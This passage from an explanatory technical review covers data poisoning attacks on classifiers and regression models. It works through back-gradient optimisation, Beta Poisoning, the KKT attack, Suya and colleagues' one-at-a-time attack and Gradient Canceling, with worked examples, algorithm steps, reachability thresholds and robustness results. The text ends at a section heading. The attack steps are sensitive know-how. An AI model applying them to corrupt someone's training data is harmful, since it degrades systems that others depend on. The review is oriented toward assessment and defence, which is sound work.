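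Muñoz-González, Wongrassamee and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, used a different method, which doesn't require training to reach an exact minimum. Many models train by a series of small updates, each a formula that a computer can differentiate. The attacker can trace the effect of the crafted point x through every update to find how it changes the final parameters.

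In the worked example, suppose training starts from a slope of 0 and each update subtracts 0.02 times the gradient of the training loss. Then dw/dx is −0.06 after one update, −0.154 after five, and −0.172 after ten, so the attacker gets close to the exact value of −0.1745 without inverting the Hessian.

The usual way to differentiate through a long training run is to store the parameters after every update, which takes a lot of memory. Back-gradient optimisation avoids this by running the updates in reverse to recover earlier parameters from later ones. Muñoz-González and colleagues used it to extend poisoning from two-class problems to multi-class problems and to neural networks. They also found that points crafted against one learning algorithm could damage others.

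### Beta Poisoning, a cheap alternative

For linear classifiers, an attacker may not need the gradient of the bilevel problem. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues (2021) proposed a heuristic called Beta Poisoning, which places a point where examples of one class are most common and gives it the label of another class. With enough of these points, no straight boundary can separate the classes.

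To build each point, the attacker picks a few real examples of the class, such as 15 images of the digit 4, and adds them together in different proportions. Gradient ascent then adjusts the proportions (the "beta" coefficients) until the mixture lies in the densest part of the class. The attacker needs some data of the same kind, but doesn't need the defender's training set or a trained model. The attacker also adjusts far fewer numbers than if they changed each pixel value directly, with 15 instead of 784 for MNIST and 30 instead of 3,072 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

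Cinà and colleagues compared the heuristic with gradient attacks on SVMs and logistic regression. They injected 100 points into 400 clean MNIST images, or 75 points into 300 CIFAR-10 images, so ε was 25% in both cases. These are the times to craft the points at the stronger of two regularisation settings:

| Model and data | Gradient attack | Beta Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits 4 and 0 | 123 seconds | 11 seconds |
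| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 261 seconds | 11 seconds |
| SVM, frogs and ships | 116 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 16,851 seconds (4.7 hours) | 9 seconds |

For logistic regression, the gradient attack took about 86 times as long per point on the photographs as on the digits. The photographs have 3.9 times as many features, so a running time that grows with the cube of the number of features would rise about 60-fold. The SVM attack shows no such jump, which suggests that running time depends heavily on how the attacker computes the gradient.

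Beta Poisoning did about as much damage as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when the models had weak regularisation (a small penalty on large weights). This is surprising because the heuristic places its points far from the solutions to the bilevel problem. In a two-dimensional example, the most damaging position for a single point was in a corner of the feasible set rather than in the middle of a class.

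A defender who knows what to look for can also spot the injected points easily. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) found that these points cluster tightly around the average of the class they are placed among. Two simple distance tests caught every injected point in MNIST and CIFAR-10 without flagging any clean ones. However, they chose the distance thresholds that gave the best results, which a real defender couldn't do without already knowing which points were injected. They also didn't test an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

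### Local optima

A heuristic can match the gradient attacks partly because those attacks don't necessarily find the most damaging points. Gradient ascent stops wherever no small move increases the loss, and a much more damaging point may lie elsewhere.

Even the model with one slope has this problem. With ten clean points and y fixed at −3, the result depends on where the attacker starts:

| Starting x | Where the point goes | Slope | Test loss |
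|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stops at x = 7.93 | −0.19 | 0.71 |
| −1 | Stops at x = −1.26 | 1.19 | 0.02 |
| −4 | Keeps moving left | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0.5 |

An attacker who starts at −1 finds a nearly harmless point and might wrongly conclude that the model is robust. The most damaging point is at 7.93, but to reach it from −1 the attacker would have to pass through x = 0, where the injected point has no effect on the slope.

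Biggio and colleagues crafted several attack points by optimising them one at a time, and acknowledged that optimising them all together could work better. The point that does the most damage alone may be a poor choice when combined with others.

Better gradient algorithms can still miss the most damaging training point. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, Solla and Royset (2026) proved that their method converges to stationary points, where the gradient gives no direction for improvement, but not that these points are the best overall. They also used the method to choose a model's regularisation settings, which is a bilevel problem like finding the most damaging point. It often beat a simple grid search, but some runs ended with an error more than 20% higher.

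### Trying to prove that an attack is optimal

Starting the gradient search from many different points makes a poor result less likely, but ruling out a better attack requires an upper bound on the loss that any attack within the budget could cause. If the best known attack reaches that bound, it is optimal. Otherwise, an undiscovered attack could raise the loss further by at most the remaining difference.

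Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, computed such bounds for a model with a penalty on large weights. In their version of the problem, the attacker adds a fixed number of points, split evenly between two labels, and chooses their features, each between 0 and 1, to maximise the loss on the clean training data.

Because of the penalty, training has exactly one solution, the parameters at which the gradient is zero. Costa and colleagues can therefore replace the inner optimisation with the equation "gradient = 0" without approximation. The resulting single-level problem is still hard because the equation contains the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability, and multiplies the unknown features by the unknown weights. Both the sigmoid and this product make the problem nonconvex, meaning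 that it can have local optima that are not the best solution overall.

The new formulation removes the sigmoid. For any score s and any number a between 0 and 1,

log(1 + eˢ) + a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) − as ≥ 0

The left side is zero only when a equals the sigmoid of s. Costa and colleagues give each training point its own a and require the sum of these expressions to be at most zero. None of them can be negative, so each must be zero, and every a must equal the correct probability. Combined with the training equation, this requirement becomes a convex constraint. After a change of variables, the only remaining nonconvex parts are products of two unknowns whose ranges are known. A solver can split those ranges into ever smaller pieces and compute a bound for each.

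Costa and colleagues ran the method 128 times, using four combinations of formulation and variable bounds on eight datasets, with ε from 5% to 20%. Every run reached its one-hour limit without proving an attack optimal. They report that earlier work on ridge regression, a linear model that predicts numbers, had proven optimality only for toy examples.

The new formulation produced tighter upper bounds on the loss an attack could cause. A simple formula that needs no solver gave bounds 4.2% to 227% above the loss from the best attack found, and solving the direct formulation never improved on them. With the new formulation, the gaps were 4.2% to 78.3%. On a breast-cancer dataset with 205 clean training examples and 10 injected points, the best attack found produced a loss of 45.6, and the new formulation lowered the upper bound from 149 to 74. An undiscovered attack could therefore cause at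 most 62% more loss than the known one, compared with 227% under the simple formula.

The table shows results for four of the datasets. The accuracy drops come from a separate experiment, in which Costa and colleagues ran a local solver from five random starting points and averaged over five random splits of the data.

| Dataset | Accuracy drop, ε = 5% | Accuracy drop, ε = 20% | Gap with simple formula, ε = 5% | Gap with new formulation, ε = 5% |
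|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.4 points | 9.9 points | 227% | 62% |
| Counterfeit banknotes | 13.2 points | 28.7 points | 43% | 18% |
| Spam | 26.0 points | 26.7 points | 10% | 6% |
| Stock-market direction | 1.2 points | 0.3 points | 4% | 4% |

The damage varied widely at the same ratio. The small drop for the stock-market data doesn't indicate a robust model, because the clean model was right only 51% of the time and had little accuracy to lose. The result for spam may overstate the danger, since the attacker could choose combinations of word frequencies that no real email would have.

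A small gap in loss also doesn't guarantee a small gap in accuracy. On the spam data, the loss from the attack rose from about 908 to 998 as ε went from 5% to 20%, while the drop in accuracy barely changed. The bounds apply to the loss on the clean training data, so an undiscovered attack could stay within the bounds and still cause more test errors than the known one. The bounds also depend on a small numerical restriction that keeps the solver from taking the logarithm of zero.

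The new formulation's advantage over the simple formula generally shrank as the budget ε increased, probably because each injected point adds more products of unknowns for the solver to bound.

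## Choosing a bad model first, then finding the points that produce it

Gradient ascent on the test loss is slow because the attacker must recompute how the trained model responds each time an injected point moves. The attacker can avoid this by first picking a target model, a specific set of parameter values that produces many errors, and then looking for points that make training produce that model.

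### Cancelling the clean data's gradient

Training settles where the gradient of the total loss is zero. For it to settle at a target θ*, the injected points must satisfy

Σᵢ ∇θ ℓ(zᵢ, θ*) + Σⱼ ∇θ ℓ((xⱼ, yⱼ), θ*) = 0

The first sum covers the clean examples and the second covers the injected points. If training penalises large weights, the gradient of the penalty is added to the first sum. Because θ* is fixed, the attacker computes the first sum only once. Only the injected points are unknown, so the problem no longer has one optimisation inside another.

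If the training loss is strictly convex, its gradient can be zero at only one model, so points that make it zero at θ* are certain to produce θ*. A neural network's loss can have a zero gradient at many models, and training may settle on one other than θ*.

Take the one-slope model again, with ten clean points at x = 1 and y = 1, and suppose injected inputs and labels must lie between −3 and 3. The attacker wants a slope of −1, which gives the wrong sign for every clean point. At that slope each clean point has a gradient of 1 × (−1 − 1) = −2, so the injected gradients must add up to +20. An injected point contributes x(−x − y), which is at most 2.25, at (1.5, −3). Eight points can therefore contribute only 18, which isn't enough. Nine copies of (5/3, −3) contribute exactly 20, and retraining confirms the result:

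w = (10 − 45)/(10 + 25) = −1

The attacker found these points without retraining or inverting anything. But it may not be possible to produce the chosen target model within the budget, so the choice matters a great deal.

### The KKT attack

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, named their attack after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the equations that hold at the solution of an optimisation problem. The attacker builds many candidate targets and tries them all:

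1. Train a model on the clean data.
2. Select the test examples on which this model's loss is above some threshold, flip their labels, and add several copies of each to the clean data.
3. Train on this enlarged set. The resulting parameters are a candidate target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other thresholds and numbers of copies.
5. For each candidate, discard the flipped examples and find injected points, within the budget, whose gradients come as close as possible to cancelling the clean data's gradient.
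6. Train on the clean data plus these points, measure the test error, and keep the points that cause the most errors.

The flipped examples push the candidate toward errors on the test set. Choosing examples on which the clean model already has high loss keeps the candidate's loss on the clean data low. This matters because the defender's training minimizes total loss, and at ε = 3% there are about 33 clean examples for every injected one. If the candidate fits the clean data badly, some other model will probably have a lower total loss, even if it fits the injected points poorly, and training will produce that model instead.

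A short argument shows why the candidates fit the clean data fairly well. A candidate minimises the total loss on the clean and flipped examples together, so its total can't be higher than the clean model's. Since losses are never negative, it follows that

candidate's average clean loss ≤ clean model's average clean loss + (flipped ÷ clean examples) × clean model's average loss on the flipped examples

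If there are 5% as many flipped examples as clean ones, and the clean model's average loss on the flipped examples is 0.4, the candidate's loss on the clean examples is at most 0.02 higher than the clean model's. The clean model's loss on the flipped examples tends to be low because it fit their original labels poorly.

A model can make many more errors without a large rise in loss. This is because an example just on the wrong side of the decision boundary counts as a full error, but its loss is only slightly higher than that of an example just on the right side.

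Koh and colleagues tested the attack on a linear SVM that filters spam, trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron collection. They generated 99 candidate target models and dropped each one with both a lower test error and a higher training loss than some other candidate, leaving 48. Aiming for a very bad model that the attack couldn't reach within its budget sometimes did more damage than exactly reproducing a less bad one.

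### Why two distinct points are enough

With ε = 3%, the attacker in this experiment can inject 124 emails, each described by 5,116 word counts. To choose each email separately, the attacker would have to set more than 600,000 numbers. Koh and colleagues proved that the attacker can choose just two emails, one per class, and repeat them.

The theorem applies to a defender who discards every point outside a fixed feasible set and then trains a two-class SVM or logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. For each class, the feasible inputs must form a convex set, meaning any average of feasible inputs is also feasible. If some set of m injected points makes training produce a given model, then copies of just two points, one from each class, can produce the same model with at most m points in total. The theorem allows fractional copies, such as 61.4 copies of one point, so a real attacker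 has to round the counts.

An attacker can replace the points injected against an SVM with copies of two distinct points, one for each label, because injected points affect the trained model only through the sum of their gradients at that model. A point inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary has a gradient of −y times its input, where y is its label. Three such points labeled +1, at (0, 3), (1, 1) and (2, 2), therefore have the same total effect as three copies of their average, (1, 2). The average is feasible because the feasible set is convex, and it can't fall outside the margin if none of the three points did. The attacker can average the points labeled −1 in the same way.

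In logistic regression, each point's pull also depends on how confidently the model classifies it, so the replacement is a weighted average. The proof shows the attacker never needs more copies than before. The proof also extends to other losses that depend only on the margin if they are smooth and convex, always fall as the margin grows, and meet a condition on how quickly their slope changes.

The theorem reduces the number of distinct points but not the total, so if a model requires 124 injected emails, the attacker still has to insert 124. The convexity condition also fails for real emails, because the average of two emails may contain half a word. Koh and colleagues allowed fractional word counts when solving the problem, then rounded them at random, which gives slightly different emails.

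For an SVM, having only two distinct points makes step 5 easy. Once the attacker chooses the number of copies for each class, the gradients depend linearly on the two inputs, so a standard solver can find the best pair. Koh and colleagues tried seven ways of splitting the budget between the classes. The attack raised the test error to 17% in 27 seconds on two processor cores. A gradient attack using the inverse Hessian took 286 minutes to reach the same error, even with a graphics processor.

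The method scales badly to more classes. An SVM with k classes may need k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for the ten digits, and the number of ways to split the budget among them grows exponentially with k².

The attack also uses the test examples to build its targets. When Koh and colleagues gave the attacker only the training data, the error under attack with filters in place fell from 22.6% to 16.5%. That is still far above the clean error of 2.9%, so keeping the test set private gives limited protection.

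### Adding one point at a time

The KKT attack needs to know the number of injected points in advance, and it doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be close to the target. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, addressed both problems with a simple loop:

1. Train a model on the clean data and the points injected so far.
2. Find the feasible point for which this model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most.
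3. Inject that point, and repeat until the largest difference is small or the budget runs out.

The attack adds points that the target model fits well and the current model fits badly, so training on them moves the current model toward the target. In the one-slope example, it first adds (3, −3), which lowers the slope from 1 to 0.05. A second copy lowers it to −0.29. The attack then chooses smaller inputs, and the slope reaches −0.89 after nine points and passes −1 with the twelfth. The exact solution needs only nine points, but this attack gets close to the target without fixing the number of points in advance.

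Suya and colleagues proved that the attack converges to any target that training could produce from some dataset, provided that the loss is convex and doesn't change too steeply, and that training strongly penalises large weights in the mathematical sense (the penalty is strongly convex). They measure the distance between two models by the largest difference in loss on any feasible point. Leaving aside terms for the penalty, after T injected points at least one of the models trained along the way is within this distance of the target:

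(α(T) + L(θ*) − L(θc)) / (γT)

Here L is the total loss on the clean data, θc is the clean model, and γ is a constant for the task and target. α(T) grows only as fast as log T, so the bound shrinks toward zero as T grows. The bound is also smaller when the target has a lower loss on the clean data, for the same reason that the KKT attack needs such targets.

In an experiment on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, Suya and colleagues built two target SVMs, each with a test error of about 10%. The target with a clean loss of 4,941 took 5,810 injected points to approach, while the one with a clean loss of 3,233 took 2,432. They found the second target by updating the model as they searched for hard examples to flip, whereas Koh and colleagues always used the clean model.

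### A lower bound on the number of points

Suya and colleagues also derived a minimum number of points for reaching a target exactly. Training will choose the target only if its total loss is no higher than that of any rival model θ. If the rival fits the clean data better, the injected points have to make up the difference, and each point can contribute only so much. Without a weight penalty, this gives

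number of points ≥ (L(θ*) − L(θ)) / max [ℓ((x, y), θ) − ℓ((x, y), θ*)]

where the maximum is over all feasible points. The bound holds for every rival that fits the clean data better than the target, so the attacker can try many and keep the highest result. The models trained during the attack are convenient rivals.

In the one-slope example, the target's clean loss is 20 and the clean model's is 0. Each added point can narrow this gap by at most 18, so the attacker needs at least 20/18 ≈ 1.1 points, which rounds up to two. Comparing the target with the model of slope −0.89, which is much closer to it, gives a bound of 8.2, so any attack needs at least nine points to reach the target.

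For SVMs on real data, the gap between the attack and the bound varied:

| Task and target's intended error | Points used | ε | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7, 5% | 1,737 | 13% | 874 |
| Digits 1 and 7, 10% | 5,458 | 42% | 3,850 |
| Digits 1 and 7, 15% | 6,192 | 48% | 4,904 |
| Dogs and fish, 10% | 32 | 1.8% | 15 |
| Dogs and fish, 30% | 169 | 9.4% | 83 |

The dog and fish classifier was much easier to attack. It had 2,048 features and only 1,800 training examples, so the clean data probably constrained many of its weights only loosely.

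These bounds apply only to the model that the attack produced, and a different model with the same error may need fewer points. For the digits, the bound for the 10% model is 3,850 points, but another target model with about the same error took only 2,432. An assessor who read the bound as the number of points needed to cause a 10% error would overestimate that number by more than half.

### How it compares with earlier attacks

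With the same targets and budgets, the one-at-a-time attack and the KKT attack did similar damage to SVMs on both the digit images and the dog-and-fish images. The difference was large on logistic regression. With 181 points, the one-at-a-time attack lowered the dog-and-fish classifier's accuracy from 98.5% to 72.5%, while the KKT attack left it at 99.5%. Suya and colleagues explain that the logistic loss makes the KKT attack's search for the two points highly nonconvex. Their one-at-a-time attack's search for the next point is also nonconvex, but easier in practice.

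Choosing a target first also did more damage than maximising the loss directly. At ε = 30%, the one-at-a-time attack lowered the accuracy of the SVM for 1s and 7s from 98.9% to 84.3%. A gradient attack based on influence functions lowered it only to 97.2%, and the best of the other attacks, by Steinhardt and colleagues, lowered it to 92.9%. Part of the advantage comes from a well-chosen target, because Suya and colleagues got the 84.3% result by aiming at a model with a 15% error, found with their improved method.

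### Gradient Canceling

Neither attack transfers easily to neural networks. When Suya and colleagues applied theirs unchanged to a small network, accuracy on the targeted class fell by less than 2%, even at a poisoning ratio of 55%. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) instead returned to the gradient equation and solved it by gradient descent, which works with any differentiable model.

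Their attack, Gradient Canceling, minimises

½ ‖g + ε · h‖²

where g is the average gradient of the clean examples at the target and h is the average gradient of the injected points. The expression is zero exactly when the two cancel. In each round, the attacker computes g + εh, the gradient that remains, and moves every injected input a small step:

xⱼ ← xⱼ − η · (1/n) · ∇x∇θ ℓ((xⱼ, yⱼ), θ*) · (g + εh)

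Here η sets the size of the step and n is the number of clean examples. The update uses the same mixed derivative as the bilevel gradient but not the inverse Hessian, so a step takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation. A projection then moves any input that has left the feasible set back into it, for example by setting a pixel value of 1.2 to 1.

Lu and colleagues started from randomly chosen clean examples, kept their labels, and ran 1,000 rounds. They retrained the model only at the end, to measure the damage.

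They took most of their targets from GradPC, a method that Sun and colleagues published in 2020 for corrupting a model's parameters directly. GradPC uses gradients to change the parameters in a way that raises the loss, and limits the size of the change relative to the original parameters. An attacker who can only inject data can't overwrite the defender's parameters, but can compute the corrupted model privately and use it as a target. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which uses Gradient Canceling as a baseline, describes such a target as having low test accuracy and parameters close to the clean model's.

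These targets are much more damaging than those made by flipping labels. On MNIST, GradPC lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 92.35% to 21.48%. With this model as the target and ε = 3%, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 22.97 points, compared with 2.79 points for the attack the same researchers published in 2022.

However, the attack behind that result allowed pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the injected images to the range of the clean ones, the drop was 11.28 points. At ε = 10%, clipping reduced the drop from 63.83 points to 26.77. The clipped figures are more relevant to a system that rejects invalid inputs.

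An attacker can also make a target model easier to reach by shrinking its parameters. Halving every weight in a linear classifier leaves its predicted labels unchanged but lowers its confidence, and a bad model has a lower loss on the clean data when it is less confident in its errors. In the logistic regression experiment with ε = 3% and no clipping, halving the target's weights nearly doubled the drop in accuracy, from 22.97 points to 44.11.

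Gradient Canceling may fail to bring the remaining gradient to zero. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) points out that a small colour image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the number of parameters in most deep networks, so there may be no images that reproduce a required gradient exactly. Even if the gradient reaches zero, a network trained from a random start may end up with different parameters from the ones the attacker chose.

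### Choosing between the attacks

| | KKT attack | Suya and colleagues' attack | Gradient Canceling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of points | Fixed in advance | Grows until the attacker stops | Fixed in advance |
| Main cost | One small optimisation for each target and class split | One training run for each added point | Many gradient steps for each target |
| Guarantee | For SVMs with convex feasible sets, the best two points for a given target and split | Convergence to any attainable target if the loss is convex, plus a lower bound | None that the search will reach the target |
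| Suitable models | Two-class SVMs | SVMs and logistic regression | Any differentiable model, including deep networks |

Adding two copies of each point roughly halved the running time of the one-at-a-time attack on the digits and changed its success by at most 0.7%.

The KKT attack and Gradient Canceling use the clean data mainly to compute its average gradient at the target model. Koh and colleagues therefore expect that an attacker with a large, similar dataset could do about as well as one with the real training set, though they didn't test this.

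When one of these attacks misses its target, the assessor needs to know whether the search failed or the budget was too small. For an SVM, the budget was too small if the lower bound exceeds it. For logistic regression, Suya and colleagues couldn't compute a valid bound because they couldn't be sure of finding the largest difference in loss. Lu and colleagues derived a reachability threshold, τ, that doesn't require finding that maximum.

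## How many injected points a chosen model requires

Training can produce a target model only if the injected points cancel the clean data's gradient at the target's parameters. With many loss functions, each point can cancel only a limited amount, so the attacker needs a minimum number of points, however carefully chosen. Lu and colleagues used this limit to derive the reachability threshold τ, the injection ratio below which no injected points can make training produce the target. An assessor can calculate τ from the clean data and the target's parameters without training a model.

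### Deriving the threshold

Training can settle at a target w only if

g + ε · h = 0

where g and h are again the average gradients of the clean and injected points at w. Both are lists with one entry per parameter. Multiplying each entry of g by the matching entry of w and adding up the results gives a single number, ⟨w, g⟩. Doing the same to the whole equation gives

⟨w, g⟩ + ε · ⟨w, h⟩ = 0

The number ⟨w, g⟩ measures how fast the loss on the clean data rises when all the weights grow by the same factor. For a bad model it is usually positive, because larger weights make the model more confident in its wrong answers. The clean data therefore pull the weights toward zero, and the injected points have to pull them outward with equal force.

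In logistic regression, suppose an injected point has input x and label y, which is +1 or −1. The target's score for it is t = y(w · x), which is positive if the target classifies the point correctly. The point's loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and its outward pull works out as t/(1 + eᵗ):

| Score t | Outward pull |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.269 |
| 1.28 | 0.2785 |
| 3 | 0.142 |
| 10 | 0.0005 |

A point with a score near zero has little pull because scaling the weights hardly changes its score. A point with a high score has little pull because the target already fits it almost perfectly, so its loss can hardly fall any further. The maximum is 0.2785, at a score of about 1.28. The injected points can therefore offset at most 0.2785 × ε, which gives

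τ = max(⟨w, g⟩ / 0.2785, 0)

If ⟨w, g⟩ is negative, the clean data pull the weights outward, so the injected points must pull them inward. Points that the target model misclassifies can pull inward with unlimited strength, so τ is zero.

Lu and colleagues proved that, for two classes and unrestricted inputs, a ratio of τ is also sufficient. The attacker can place every injected point at the same location, in the direction of g and just far enough out to score 1.28. The limit on a point's outward pull depends on the loss. For the hinge loss, which SVMs use, the maximum is 1, reached when the point is exactly on the margin.

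### Why least squares has no threshold

With squared loss, nothing limits a point's pull, so one extreme point can do the work of many. In the one-slope example with ten clean points, the attacker needed nine injected points to get a slope of −1. Without limits on inputs and labels, a single point at (1, −21) is enough:

w = (10 − 21)/(10 + 1) = −1

With 1,000 clean points, one point at (1, −2001) does the same. Lu and colleagues proved that an attacker can reach any least-squares model with any positive injection ratio, even if training penalises large weights. In their test on a small regression problem, Gradient Canceling reached the target at every ratio they tried. At lower ratios, the injected points lay farther from the clean data.

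A filter that rejects extreme inputs and labels is very important for least squares, because without one, limiting an attacker to very few injected points gives no protection.

### A worked example

The number of injected points required depends on the target model, and some very bad targets require few. Logistic regression is therefore not necessarily much safer, even though each point's outward pull is limited.

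Suppose a classifier has only one parameter, a weight w. Every clean point has a signed input (the input times its label) of +1. For example, half the points could be at +1 with label +1 and the other half at −1 with label −1. Any positive w classifies them all correctly, and any negative w gets them all wrong.

At w = −1, the clean gradient is −1/(1 + e⁻¹) = −0.731. Multiplying by w gives 0.731, so τ = 0.731/0.2785 = 2.63, and the attacker needs 2.63 injected points for every clean one. At w = −0.1, the gradient is −0.525 and τ = 0.0525/0.2785 = 0.19. Both models misclassify everything, but the second needs less than a tenth as many points because it is much less confident in its errors.

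To score 1.28 when w is −0.1, however, a point needs a signed input of about −12.8, far outside the range of the clean data. If inputs must lie between −1 and 1, the attacker's best choice is −1. Each injected point then pulls with a strength of 0.475, against 0.525 for each clean point, so the attacker needs 0.525/0.475 = 1.11 injected points per clean point.

| Target | Ratio needed, any input | Signed input used | Ratio needed, inputs from −1 to 1 |
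|---|---|---|---|
| w = −1 | 2.63 | −1.28 | 2.72 |
| w = −0.1 | 0.19 | −12.8 | 1.11 |
| w = −0.01 | 0.018 | −128 | 1.01 |

With 1,000 clean points, the attacker must inject 189 points to reach w = −0.1 if any input is allowed and 1,106 if inputs are restricted. If the attacker only wants w to be negative, a single unrestricted point at about −2,300 is enough, and the model then misclassifies all 1,000 clean points. With restricted inputs, any negative target requires more than 1,000 injected points.

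The feasible set can therefore matter more than the number of points. When the system restricts which inputs it accepts, the formula for τ still gives a valid minimum, but an attacker can need several times that amount. An assessor who ignores these restrictions may greatly underestimate the attacker's required budget.

Limiting each feature separately may help less than this example suggests. An image has hundreds of pixels, and an attacker who changes all of them slightly in the right direction can give the image an extreme score while keeping every pixel valid.

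### Testing the threshold

Lu and colleagues tested the formula on a two-dimensional problem with 200 clean points. They chose a grid of target models that misclassified every point and calculated τ for each. Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the injection ratio reached τ.

Another example had three clean points and a target with a τ of 0.67. At a ratio of 0.52, the attack failed with every step size tried. Dividing the target's weights by 1.1 lowered τ to 0.51, and the attack then succeeded immediately at the same ratio.

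In higher-dimensional problems, the attack generally needed a ratio somewhat above τ. Lu and colleagues think this is because the search for points becomes harder, so a failed attack just above τ doesn't show that the target is unreachable.

### Most of the damage can come below the threshold

τ applies to one exact set of parameters. An attacker who wants errors has no need to hit that target exactly, and a model somewhere between it and the clean one may be nearly as bad.

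This is what happened in Lu and colleagues' attack on logistic regression for all ten MNIST digits. The target's accuracy was 70.87 points below the clean model's 92.35%, and its τ was 1.15, so reproducing it should take more injected points than clean ones. The table sets the accuracy drops at 3% and 10% beside those at larger ratios:

| Injection ratio | Drop, any pixel values | Share of target's drop | Drop, clipped images |
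|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.97 points | 32% | 11.28 points |
| 10% | 63.83 points | 90% | 26.77 points |
| 100% | 67.01 points | 95% | 28.99 points |
| 115% (τ) | 69.66 points | 98% | not reported |

At a ratio of 10%, less than a tenth of τ (115%), the attack already did 90% of the target's damage. Taking τ as the ratio needed for serious harm would therefore have greatly overestimated how many points an attacker needs.

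The results also support the lesson that the feasible set can matter more than the number of injected points. With clipped images, raising the injection ratio from 10% to 100% lowered the model's accuracy by only another 2.2 points. Keeping the ratio at 10% but allowing any pixel values instead lowered it by another 37 points.

The 1.15 threshold also isn't a proven minimum. Lu and colleagues calculated it with the two-class constant, 0.2785, because this predicted their results better. For ten classes, the constant they could prove is about 1.10, which lowers the threshold to about 0.29. Ratios of 3% and 10% are below even that, so no attack could have reproduced the target exactly with so few points.

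Halving the target's weights lowered its τ from 1.15 to 0.54. With this target and a ratio of 100%, accuracy fell by 79.55 points, more than the target would have lost, so the retrained model evidently differed from the target.

The lower bounds that come with the one-at-a-time attack have the same limitation, as *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes.

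τ can still be useful for ranking. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used it to estimate which wrong answer an attacker could most easily induce for a given image. They changed the clean model's parameters just enough to produce each wrong answer and calculated τ for the result. This takes no attack and no retraining. For neural networks, though, τ is only a necessary condition, so a low value doesn't guarantee that an attack will work.

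### Why some datasets resist attack

An assessor can look at the data to estimate the damage from any attack, rather than the number of points needed to reach one target model. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four attacks on linear models at ε = 3%, including the KKT attack and the one-at-a-time attack. On most datasets the four attacks did similar damage, but it varied more than tenfold between datasets.

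Suya and colleagues explain this with three quantities, all measured along the direction in which the clean model's score changes. Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes. Spread is the standard deviation within the classes. The feasible range is the distance between the lowest and highest scores that an injected point could have. These are the results for SVMs, with the error increase from the best of the four attacks:

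| Dataset | Clean error | Error increase | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ feasible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
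| Enron spam, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The clean error is a poor guide to vulnerability. Suya and colleagues filtered the Enron data by removing the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary, which cut the clean error to 0.2% but did not protect the model against the attacks. The Adult model had a clean error of about 20%, yet the attacks raised its error by only 3.2 percentage points.

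The separation between classes relative to their spread and the width of the feasible range both seem to matter. The dog and fish classes are better separated relative to their spread than the digits 4 and 9, but the attacks did more damage to them, probably because their feasible range is much wider.

Moving the boundary adds less error when the classes are further apart, because fewer examples lie near it. Suppose each class follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and the boundary starts midway between their centres. If the centres are 4 standard deviations apart, moving the boundary by one standard deviation raises the error from 2.3% to 8.0%. If they are 6 apart, the same move raises it from 0.13% to only 1.1%.

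Suya and colleagues derived the optimal attack for this case, using a classifier whose only parameters are the position of the boundary and which side is positive. The attacker needs only the two most extreme feasible inputs, each with the wrong label. If the feasible range is wide enough for the attacker's budget, these points make the classifier swap the labels of the two sides. The error then becomes 100% minus the clean error, so although well-separated classes are harder to swap, a successful swap causes a higher error on them.

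For linear models in general, they proved an upper bound on the error that any attack can cause. Training minimises the total loss, so the trained model's total loss can't be higher than the clean model's on the same data. With the hinge loss, every error costs at least 1, and the clean model's loss on an injected point is at most 1 plus the feasible range. Leaving aside sampling error and the weight penalty,

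error after attack ≤ clean model's loss + ε × (1 + feasible range)

Suppose the clean model's loss is 0.05 and ε is 3%. Then no attack can push the error above 14% if the feasible range is 2, or above 38% if it is 10. Unlike τ, this bound covers every target at once, but it is often too loose to be useful. With a range of 40, for example, it exceeds 100%.

The study also suggests ways to make a dataset more resistant. Filters that removed outliers from the Enron data raised the ratio of separation to feasible range from 0.01 to 0.11. The attacks then raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without filters. The improvement was modest for such a large change in the ratio, perhaps because the two classes still overlapped as much as before.

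In a small test with photographs of trucks and ships, Suya and colleagues trained linear models on features from neural networks of varying quality. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the damage from poisoning fell, with a correlation of −0.98 between the damage and each ratio. The networks had learned from clean data, so an attacker who could poison that earlier training might undo the benefit.

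These results are mostly correlations, and the ratios can't predict how many percentage points an attack will lower accuracy by. Suya and colleagues also didn't test Gradient Canceling. The datasets at the top of the table resisted four attacks, but a better attack might do more damage.

### The worst case for any learner

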